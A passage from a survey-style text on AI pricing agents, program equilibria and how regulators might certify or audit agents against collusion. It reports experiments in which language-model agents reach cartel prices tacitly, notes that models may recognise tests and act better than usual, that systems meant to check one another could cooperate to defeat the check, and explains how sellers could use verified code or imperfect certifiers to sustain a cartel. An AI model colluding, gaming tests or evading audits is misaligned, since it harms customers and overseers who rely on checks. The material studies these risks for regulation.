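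Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with a suitable measure of difference, similarity alone can support any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff its opponent could hold it to. Full access to code allows the same outcomes, including very unequal ones. Natural measures of difference support a smaller range. With these measures, in a simple class of symmetric games that includes the example, any equilibrium that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other gives both the same payoff. The players then have less to disagree about in choosing an equilibrium.

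To test whether learning could find such policies, the researchers built a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are complicated functions that a neural network has to learn. They first trained each network separately to do well against an exact copy of itself and against networks with random weights. This taught the networks to cooperate with similar opponents and defect against different ones. The researchers then trained the networks in pairs, with each in turn learning its best response to the other.

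With this preparation, 26 of 28 pairs ended in partial cooperation. Without it, all 26 pairs essentially defected. On a scale where mutual defection scores −5 and mutual cooperation −1, the prepared networks averaged −2.77, a little over halfway to full cooperation. They had cooperated almost fully after the first stage but quickly lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that training against random networks prepares agents poorly for a competently trained opponent, so these agents may cooperate with rivals that are too different from them.

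### What each kind of check reveals

A developer could let an opponent check its agent's source code, weights, training or past behaviour.

| What the opponent can check | What it can infer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of a short program | What the program will do, if a proof or simulation finishes | Whether this is the program that will play |
| Weights of a neural network | Its output on any input the opponent tries | Its output on all other inputs |
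| Training procedure | What the training rewarded | Which policy the network learned |
| Behaviour in tests | What the agent did on those inputs | How it acts outside the tests |

A rival with a language model's correct weights may still not know its policy, because the policy also depends on the model's prompt, the notes in its memory and the tools it can use.

An agent learns even less about its opponent from the training procedure. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained Q-learners with the same algorithm in the same market, but the learners punished price cuts in different ways, so knowing the training procedure would not have let a rival predict their response to a particular price.

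Duclaux and colleagues explain why testing an agent from the outside can fail. They say a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but takes a different action. If both players can do this, program equilibria without randomisation produce exactly the corresponding Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect, whatever else they know about each other. A developer can keep an agent's test results the same while changing what it does on every other input, so tests can deter defection only if the agent cannot tell them apart from real play.

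### Proving facts about a private model

Developers usually want to keep their weights and training data secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about them without revealing them. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that ties it to specific weights without disclosing them, and then proves that a claim holds for those weights.

The strongest claim of this kind is that the weights came from running a stated training procedure on a fixed set of data. This is much harder to prove than a single output because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, training is long, often random, and orders of magnitude more complex. The proof must cover every update to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the computational overhead reported for earlier systems with that of its own method, which proves only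 how well a finished model scores. Its comparison table also includes *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which covers the training of a small set of extra weights added to a language model.

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A whole training run | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitment |
| One training step | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes |
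| One training step | Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | 5 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step | Extra weights in a language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
| A test score | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |

At 15 minutes per step, proving 10,000 training steps of the larger image classifier would take more than 100 days. Proving the same number of fine-tuning steps, at 17 seconds each, would take about two days. Checking the finished proof takes a fraction of a second in both cases, so the developer does almost all the computation. Nobody can yet prove the full training of a large language model with a reasonable amount of computation.

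Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to the model's weights before an auditor chooses the test inputs, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score, which requires a single pass through the network regardless of how long training took. The times in the table are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic inputs of 512 tokens (roughly words), so a complete proof might take longer.

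A proof of a test score shows which committed weights produced it, but the score describes behaviour only on the test inputs. The model could recognise a test and behave better than usual. The proof also doesn't show that the developer later deploys the same model. To verify that, an opponent would need a further proof with each decision.

An opponent would prefer a guarantee that covers a whole range of inputs. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of such guarantees, but a proof took 45 seconds for a digit-recognition network with three layers of only 20 units each. Proving that a language model will cooperate with every honest partner would be much harder.

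### How accurate a check must be

Fortunately, a check can support cooperation even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose that a certifier examines every agent, and that cooperators cooperate with any partner that passes and defect against any partner that fails. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and cooperators always pass. A cooperator that meets another earns 3. A defector that meets a cooperator earns 5 if it passes by mistake and 1 if it fails. If it passes with probability $f$, its average payoff is

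$$5f+(1-f)=1+4f.$$

This is at most 3 when $f \le 1/2$, so a defector among cooperators gains nothing even if the certifier wrongly passes it half of the time.

False rejections lower the limit slightly. If each cooperator independently fails 10 percent of the time, two cooperators that meet have four possible results:

| Result of the checks | Probability | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 81% | 3 |
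| Only this agent passes | 9% | 5 |
| Only its partner passes | 9% | 0 |
| Neither passes | 1% | 1 |

The average is 2.89 instead of 3, so $1+4f\le 2.89$ and $f$ can be at most about 0.47. The change is small because when only one of them fails, it loses 3 but its partner gains 2.

A shortage of cooperators matters much more. Cooperators lose 1 whenever they meet a defector that has passed by mistake, since they get 0 instead of 1. If a share $x$ of the population cooperates and cooperators always pass, defectors do no better than cooperators when

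$$f\le\frac{2x}{1+3x}.$$

The limit is 0.4 if half the population cooperates and about 0.15 if a tenth does. A certifier accurate enough to sustain cooperation may therefore not be accurate enough to start it.

These limits apply to an agent's overall chance of passing. A defector with a 10 percent chance of passing each attempt is more likely than not to pass at least once in seven independent attempts, so the certifier would have to limit or record repeated applications. A developer may also build its agent specifically to pass, and if the agent can recognise the tests, $f$ could be close to 1.

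### Learning about an opponent from its play

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn about each other without any certificate. LOLA does this only in part, because each agent needs to know how its opponent learns. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) object in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that such methods depend on fixed assumptions about the opponent's learning rule, and that these assumptions are often inconsistent when both agents make them. Their agents infer what kind of opponent they face from its actions during the game.

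The agents played 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In half of the games, the opponent was another learning agent. In the other half, it was a fixed strategy drawn at random, defined by its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. Agents were not told which type of opponent they faced. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under each of two standard kinds of training algorithm.

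Weis and colleagues traced this to a sequence of three steps:

1. Training against varied opponents teaches an agent to identify its opponent during a game and adapt to it.
2. Another agent can exploit this by rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating, while taking more than an equal share. This is known as extortion.
3. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both learn to cooperate more.

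Separate experiments confirmed each step. An agent trained against a frozen, adaptive opponent learned to extort it, and two extorting agents trained against each other became more cooperative.

The researchers also removed one part of the training at a time. Agents that trained only against another learner defected, because they had no reason to learn to adapt to different opponents. Agents also defected when they were told at the start whether their opponent was a learner or a particular fixed strategy. Knowing more about an opponent helped in many earlier examples, but here the information identified the opponent without committing it to anything. It also meant the agents didn't need to adapt during the game, and adapting was what made them open to each other's influence.

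Inference from play requires no access to code and no trusted certifier, but it takes many rounds, so it cannot support cooperation between agents that meet only once. The learning agents in this experiment also trained against each other, and it is not known whether agents from separate training runs would cooperate as well. There is some reason for doubt, because Eschenbaum and colleagues' Q-learners stopped colluding when they met new partners.

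### Visible restrictions on an agent

Sometimes an opponent can see which AI product a person uses and knows what it will refuse to do. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each person chooses between a "moral" AI that can only cooperate and an unconstrained one that can also defect. Each sees the other's choice of AI before acting.

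In Ao and Wu's model, some people are selfish and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation but cannot recognise one another. Their illustration uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the extra satisfaction worth 3. Without AI, conditional cooperators will risk cooperating only if they make up at least half of the population. With a visible moral AI, some of them will cooperate once they make up more than a sixth. Choosing the moral AI is risky, but any conditional cooperator on the other side will cooperate in return.

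Suppose that conditional cooperators make up a third of the population. Ao and Wu's formulas imply that 60 percent of them choose the moral AI, which is 20 percent of everyone. The average payoffs, leaving out the extra satisfaction, are then:

| Person | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with the moral AI | 1.0 |
| Conditional cooperator with the unconstrained AI | 1.4 |
| Selfish person | 1.8 |

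Without AI, everybody would defect and earn 1. The moral AI therefore raises the average payoff, but selfish people gain the most because they can defect against anyone who uses it. Ao and Wu assume that the types that earn more become more common over time. Conditional cooperators then decline to a sixth of the population, when nobody chooses the moral AI and everyone defects again. The population ends up with fewer conditional cooperators than before the AI was introduced.

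Suppose people see each other's choice of AI only some of the time. A restriction that the other side cannot see does not influence it, although it still prevents the user from defecting. If people see the choice half the time, they stop using the moral AI once conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population instead of a sixth. Hiding the choice therefore reduces cooperation but leaves more conditional cooperators in the long run. Ao and Wu do not fully solve the case in which people see the choice less than a third of the time. If people never saw it, the moral AI could not influence the other side, and conditional cooperators would again need to make up half the population.

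A restriction that occasionally fails has the opposite effect. If it fails rarely enough, others still cooperate with its user, who sometimes gets a chance to defect. People therefore keep using the moral AI when conditional cooperators are even scarcer, and the number of these cooperators falls further.

The moral AI does badly because it cooperates with everyone. CliqueBot and DupocBot avoid being exploited this way because they defect against programs that would defect against them. Ao and Wu get a similar effect by letting people refuse to play after they see the other player's AI. In one equilibrium, everyone then uses the moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't, so selfish people have no advantage. But in other equilibria, selfish people still do better. In the model, preferences shift slowly across a human population, so it is weak evidence about how quickly a market of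 AI products would change.

### How sellers could use the same checks

Two sellers in the standard test market could each submit a program that charges the monopoly price of 1.925 if it can verify that its rival's program follows the same rule, and the Nash price of 1.473 otherwise. Each seller earns 0.337 if both do so, while a seller that submits anything else earns at most 0.223. These payoffs are the same as with the delegation mediator, but the sellers need no third party to set the prices.

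The sellers could also rely on an imperfect certifier. A seller that plans to undercut earns 0.412 if it passes the check by mistake and 0.223 if it fails, even if it learns the result before setting its price. Undercutting is unprofitable as long as

$$f\le\frac{0.3375-0.2229}{0.4117-0.2229}\approx 0.61.$$

The cartel survives if the certifier catches a cheater with a probability of at least 0.39. This equals the minimum discount factor under the grim trigger, because the probability of detection replaces the weight on future rounds.

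Similarity between agents could serve the same purpose. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that agents might recognize that they share a code base, and sellers that buy the same pricing software may already know that their agents do. A seller could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show a rival that its program follows the cartel's rule without revealing anything else about the program.

Duclaux and colleagues raise the same concern about AI systems meant to check one another. If each system could gain by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports, cooperation between them defeats the check. The researchers ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs and varied how much each could learn about its opponent. With more information, the programs could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium, and a population in which successful programs spread also cooperated more, except in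 narrow ranges where information was scarce. The researchers conclude that designers of such checks should control how much the systems can learn about each other.

A cartel based on verified code would leave better evidence than one based on parallel prices. Courts cannot observe managers' strategies, but if a program charges more only after verifying its rival's program, that strategy is written in its code.

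## Certifying and auditing agents against collusion

A marketplace that wants to admit only agents that price competitively needs someone to certify them. A certifier could attest that an agent's algorithm belongs to a safe class, such as the domination-avoiding learners, which requires access to the algorithm. It could also attest that the agent's record of prices and sales is consistent with competition, which requires only data, or that the agent behaved well in tests, which requires a working copy of the agent.

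### Prohibiting properties of algorithms

A regulator can inspect an algorithm but not a manager's thoughts, so Harrington proposed in 2018 that competition law prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties linked to collusion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes two methods he discussed for finding those properties. The regulator could read the source code, or run the algorithm on simulated inputs and observe the prices it sets.

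Both methods work well on simple programs. A grim trigger takes a few lines of code, and a frozen policy of the kind Calvano and colleagues trained covers only 225 situations, so a computer can check them all. But a language-model agent that reads the last 100 rounds could face about $10^{235}$ price records, even with only 15 prices per seller, and an auditor can learn almost nothing from its source code about how it will respond. Hartline and colleagues add that expert review is costly and may expose trade secrets. A seller could also hide collusion from simulated tests, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

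Any such prohibition will ban some competitive algorithms and allow some collusive ones. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) cite San Francisco's ban on automated rent-setting as a rule that also excludes software that helps competition. Calder-Wang and Kim found that pricing software lowered rents during a recession. Hartline, Wang and Zhang also review a milder proposal by Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner, in which each seller attaches a monitoring program to its own algorithm so that the combination has no regret. Nobody would then need to understand the original algorithm. The monitor would have to eliminate the right kind of regret, though, because sellers without external regret can still charge very high prices.

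### Auditing what an algorithm did

Hartline and colleagues propose auditing a seller's pricing algorithm using market data, without inspecting the algorithm itself. A seller passes if it approximately best responded to the conditions it faced, whatever its rivals were doing. They measure this by average swap regret per round, which they call calibrated regret. For example, a hotel that charges more on busy weekdays passes if, on the days it charged each price, no other single price would have earned it much more. Competitors whose prices move together because demand does can therefore pass the audit.

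External regret would be too lenient a test. In one example, seller 1 can recognise customers who would pay little for either product. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as seller 2. No single price would have earned seller 1 more, so its external regret is not positive, but it would gain by charging 0.60 whenever it charges 0.66. The 2025 paper shows that the problem remains when neither seller has such information. One seller can lead a mean-based learner to high prices for a constant share of all rounds, while both keep their external regret close to zero.

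The audit starts from a transcript in which the seller records, for each round, the probability it gave to every price, the price it drew and the amount it sold. The seller can use cryptography to prove that it drew the price from those probabilities.

The transcript shows sales only at the price the seller charged, so the auditor has to estimate what it would have sold at the others. If $\pi^t(p)$ is the probability of price $p$ in round $t$ and $x^t(p)$ the share of customers who buy at that price, the estimate is

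$$\hat{x}^t(p)=\begin{cases}x^t(p)/\pi^t(p) & \text{if the seller charged } p,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a seller in the test market usually charges the monopoly price of 1.925 but charges 1.662 with 1 percent probability. Against a rival at 1.925, the lower price would attract about 62 percent of customers. The auditor records 0 for that price in about 99 rounds out of 100 and 62 (0.62 divided by 0.01) in the remaining round, which gives the correct average of 0.62. The method is unbiased but very noisy because the estimate depends on a few very large entries.

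The auditor then calculates regret for an assumed cost $c$:

$$\hat{R}(c)=\max_{\sigma}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi^t}\left[(\sigma(p)-c)\,\hat{x}^t(\sigma(p))-(p-c)\,\hat{x}^t(p)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ assigns a replacement to each price. An auditor rarely knows a seller's true cost, so it sets a range of possible costs and uses the one that makes regret lowest. Hartline and colleagues call the result plausible calibrated regret. It gives the seller the benefit of the doubt about anything the auditor can't observe.

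Finally, the auditor chooses a target regret $r$ and adds a margin of error $\delta$. The seller passes if

$$\min_c \hat{R}(c)+\delta\le 2r.$$

If the least-used price has the same probability $\underline{\pi}$ in every round, the margin is

$$\delta=k\bar{p}\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k^2/\alpha)}{T}},$$

where $k$ is the number of prices, $\bar{p}$ the highest price and $\alpha$ the accepted chance of error. The margin puts the burden of proof on the seller, because a short or uninformative record fails whether or not the seller colluded.

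### How long the record must be

Hartline and colleagues prove that the audit is reliable after

$$T=2\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{k\bar{p}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2$$

rounds. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, a seller whose true regret is at most $r$ then passes, and one whose plausible regret is at least $2r$ fails.

These numbers are enormous even for the test market. When both sellers hold the monopoly price, each has a regret of 0.074 per round, so the target can be at most 0.037 for the audit to fail them reliably. With 15 prices up to 2.10, 95 percent confidence and a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 for every price, the formula requires about 13 trillion rounds. If the seller gave all 15 prices equal probability, the formula would still require about 3.4 billion rounds, which is more than 9,000 years at 1,000 price changes a day. Favorable data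 could cut these figures by a factor of four at most, because the margin is part of the pass rule and even a seller with an estimated regret of zero needs at least a quarter of those rounds to pass.

Many algorithms never try most prices, so Hartline and colleagues explain how to adapt them by having the seller draw a price at random in a small share of rounds and letting the original algorithm set the price in the rest. If each of 15 prices is drawn with probability 1 in 1,000, the seller prices at random in 1.5 percent of rounds. With the highest price scaled to 1, this adds at most 0.015 to the seller's regret. Ten times as much random pricing would shorten the required record almost a hundredfold, but it could push an honest seller's regret above the target.

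Banerjee later tried the audit on a learner he had designed to be noncollusive. After 10,000 rounds its estimated regret was only 0.024, but the margin of error was about 481, so the audit did not certify it. No seller in the test market can earn much more than 1 per potential customer, so a margin of 481 makes the estimate uninformative. The margin shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of rounds. At the same rate of exploration, the learner would need about 4 trillion rounds to bring the margin down to 0.024.

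The 2025 paper acknowledges that the method needs a lot of data and suggests it for online markets with very frequent transactions. Even in those markets, the current formula looks unusable without far fewer prices or a much better way to estimate sales.

### Unused prices and unknown costs

The original audit required sellers to choose every price with some probability in every round. Hartline and colleagues dropped this requirement in 2025 because a seller may have ordinary reasons to avoid certain prices (a shop might charge 2.99 but never 3.00). If a seller did not use a price, the audit now assumes it would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it used. Sales normally fall as the price rises, so this is the most the seller could have sold. They call the regret calculated this way pessimistic regret.

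A seller must still experiment enough to rule out better prices. If it charged only the Nash price of 1.473, the audit would assume that 47 percent of customers would also have paid 2.10, and the seller would appear to have missed a large profit. Hartline and colleagues prove that no method that reliably fails sellers whose regret does not vanish can be more permissive than the audit. If the seller's algorithm changes slowly, the refined audit can also use the prices the seller charged over a period instead of its stated probabilities.

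Unknown costs are a more serious weakness, because a high price may be the best response of a seller with a high cost. In the test market, the true cost is 1 and the full monopoly price is 1.925. If both sellers charge 1.925, each serves a share $s$ of about 36.5 percent, and the best-response price $c+\mu/(1-s)$ equals 1.925 at a cost $c$ of 1.53. An auditor that cannot rule out a cost of 1.53 therefore cannot rule out that the sellers are competing. A cost of 1.21 would make a shared price of 1.662 a best response, and at that price sellers with the true cost collect 61 percent of the extra profit from collusion.

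Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation of two memoryless Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. After a million rounds, the learners usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first learner's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With an illustrative threshold of 0.006, this learner would fail the audit if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the range of possible costs extended to 0.3.

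The algorithm had found high prices that happened to look competitive for a less efficient firm, though nobody had given it a false cost. The comparison also leaves out the margin of error, which would still be about 150 at that rate of exploration. Under the full rule, both this seller and an honest one would therefore fail at any assumed cost.

Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating a seller's actual costs to narrow the range. Software suppliers could also record the cost that each client enters. This would help with large firms that keep detailed accounts, but it would weaken the audit's main attraction, a clear rule that a regulator could apply from pricing data alone.

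### Certifying language-model agents by their behaviour

Riemer, Tosato and colleagues argue for testing agents in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They worry that reasoning agents can reach cartel prices without leaving evidence of a conspiracy or even an intention to collude. Collusion could then become legally indistinguishable from competition, although customers would be as badly off as under a conventional cartel.

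In their experiments, agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a market, and simply instructing them to maximise profit led to substantial tacit collusion. Prompts that discouraged collusion either made little difference or raised prices almost to the monopoly level. Riemer and colleagues and Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, both found that reading agents' stated reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard either.

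Riemer and colleagues want agents to be certified on how they behave in representative situations before they make market decisions. The researchers made the same model either extremely collusive or highly competitive with a steering vector, which shifts the network's internal activity in a chosen direction. Preliminary results suggest that steering towards competition carries over to other situations. If so, a developer whose agent failed certification might be able to fix it without training a new model.

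They present certification as the only remaining solution but say that nobody has yet developed a comprehensive one. Certification would face the same objections that Hartline and colleagues raise against simulated tests. Choosing representative situations is also difficult. Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek-R1 agents colluded in pairs but hardly at all in groups of five, so a certifier that tested the model in a five-seller market might well approve it for a two-seller one.

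### Sanctions and changes to the market

Regulators can also make collusion less profitable without certifying agents. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this on language-model agents in a market with two firms and two goods. Each firm chose how much of each good to produce and could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one good.

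One group of agents received a written ban on collusion. Another played under published rules that a simple program enforced by monitoring the quantities. The program first issued a warning, then fined a firm 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and could finally suspend it for several rounds. Firms that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced later fines. Each round, the agents saw their current status and advice on how to recover from a penalty.

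In 90 runs per condition, severe market division occurred in 50 percent of runs without rules, 44 percent with the written ban and 6 percent with enforced sanctions. The rules alone were evidently not enough, because the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs with enforced sanctions. The written ban made market division worse between pairs of agents based on GPT-5 Mini.

Garra compared remedies in the standard test market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the profit prompt. A warning that the market was monitored reduced the average price from 1.73 to 1.58. A penalty based on expected damages reduced it to 1.51. In each round, the regulator multiplied a firm's accumulated overcharges by a probability of detection that rose with the market price, and deducted the result from the profit shown to the agent. The design follows an earlier model by Harrington, in which a fixed fine does not change a cartel's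 long-run price but damages that grow with the overcharge do.

Garra's agents did not know the formula, and he found no clear sign in their plans that they had recognised the penalty. In the last 50 rounds, the penalty averaged less than 5 percent of their gross profit.

The table compares these results with Banerjee's order book, which reserves committed buyers for a seller that undercuts deeply enough. "Price index" is the collusion index calculated from prices.

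| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt (Garra) | Price index | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Expected damages (Garra) | Price index | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Third seller with random prices (Garra) | Price index, new benchmarks | 0.57 | −0.37 |
| Order book (Banerjee) | Price index | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Written ban (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Runs with severe market division | 50% | 44% |
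| Published rules with sanctions (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Runs with severe market division | 50% | 6% |

Changing the agents' payoffs worked better than instructing them in both experiments that compared the two. That agrees with the DeepSeek-R1 results, although Garra's warning had some effect. He tested only one model, with seven runs per condition, so the exact ranking of his remedies is uncertain.

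The drop in severe market division is weaker evidence of reduced collusion than it looks, because the program imposed sanctions partly for specialisation and concentration, the same two signals the researchers used to measure collusion. Agents that avoided these signals would score well even if they kept prices high in another way.

Specialisation does not always hurt customers, even when it would count as severe under the definition used by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. In the earlier experiment they set out to reproduce, firms often made about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. The price of each good was 100 minus half its total output, so each would sell for 57.50, below the Nash price of 63.33.

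Garra's damages have a different weakness, because the regulator calculated them from the Nash and monopoly prices, which nobody knows exactly in a real market. The order book needs neither those prices nor a judgement about anyone's algorithm. It closed 47 percent of the gap between the agents' price and the Nash price when the sellers had equal costs, and 36 percent when their costs differed. The marketplace or an independent buyers' agent could run it, but would have to persuade enough customers to commit in advance. Banerjee suggests using it in markets with repeat purchases, such as petrol and generic drugs.

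Garra's third seller had the largest effect on prices, but a regulator cannot create such a seller by issuing a rule, because someone would have to supply the product at those prices.

### False alarms

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports that auditing sellers for low swap regret lets regulators identify both sellers with bad algorithms and sellers whose algorithms learned a collusive strategy. The audit does not distinguish between the two groups, so failing it does not prove collusion. Hartline and colleagues respond that good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain, so a seller that wants profit has no reasonable business purpose for using a bad one.

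This answer is fair to large firms but harsh on some sellers that customers would want to keep. A discounter in the test market that charges 1.20 while its rival charges 1.473 earns about 0.078 less per round than it could. That shortfall is its regret, and it is higher than the 0.074 of a seller in a full cartel, so an auditor that knew the discounter's cost would fail it for pricing too low.

An audit that counted only the gains from cutting prices would clear the discounter, but it would also clear the second seller in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, whose frequent low prices keep a learner's price high. The full audit flags that seller, so auditors can use it without deciding whether prices can be collusive without threats.

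Other honest sellers could fail because the model is too simple. It assumes each seller's cost stays the same, but a petrol station's wholesale cost may change every week, so that no single cost would justify all its prices. The model also judges each price by sales in the same round, so a new shop with a low introductory price would appear to be making a mistake even if the customers it attracted came back later and paid more.

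Chance errors are easier to control. Suppose a regulator audits 1,000 sellers that all have sufficient records, and 20 of them collude. With an accepted error rate of 5 percent, the audit would catch about 19 of the colluders but could also fail 49 of the 980 honest sellers, so most sellers that failed would be innocent. Reducing the error rate to 0.1 percent would cut the number of honest sellers expected to fail to about one. In the test market, this would require only 43 percent more rounds, because the required number of rounds depends on the logarithm of the error rate.

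### After an update or with a new partner

Hartline and colleagues' audit evaluates a particular run of an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. In their example, a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm. If the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. They defend this on the grounds that conduct should be judged by its results, and they show that an auditor with only market data cannot do otherwise. A pass therefore does not guarantee that the seller will compete in the future.

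They suggest requiring sellers to keep passing, but the 2024 method works with a fixed number of rounds, and they leave continuous auditing as an open problem. A long record can also hide a recent change. If a seller prices competitively for the first half and charges the monopoly price alongside its rival for the second, its average regret is half of 0.074, so it would normally pass with a target of 0.037. To be sure of catching collusion that fills a tenth of the record, the auditor would have to reduce the target tenfold and collect a hundred times as many rounds.

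A certificate based on tests can expire even sooner. Fish and colleagues changed prices substantially by rewording a prompt, and Riemer and colleagues did so by changing the strength of a steering vector. An agent's notes also change in every round. The certificate would therefore have to cover the prompt, memory and other settings as well as the weights. If it covered all of them exactly, a merchant would need a new test for almost any change, while a looser certificate would permit some untested changes.

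Tests can also mislead because an agent may collude with some partners and compete with others. A certifier that tested Eschenbaum and colleagues' Q-learners against its own reference agent would have seen no collusion, because the learners stopped colluding when paired with an unfamiliar partner. It would also miss collusion by a program that charges the monopoly price only after verifying that its rival follows the same rule. An audit of market data avoids this problem because it examines the agent's conduct with its actual rivals.

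A certifier could test the agents against one another. Twenty agents form 210 possible pairs, including pairs of identical agents, and an update to any agent would require 20 new tests. Testing for markets with three sellers would involve far more combinations. The certifier would also need permission to run every developer's agent.

Even a perfectly accurate audit protects customers only if it covers every seller. The learner in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model would pass the audit despite its high price, and certifying it would not lower that price if the regulator cannot audit its rival.
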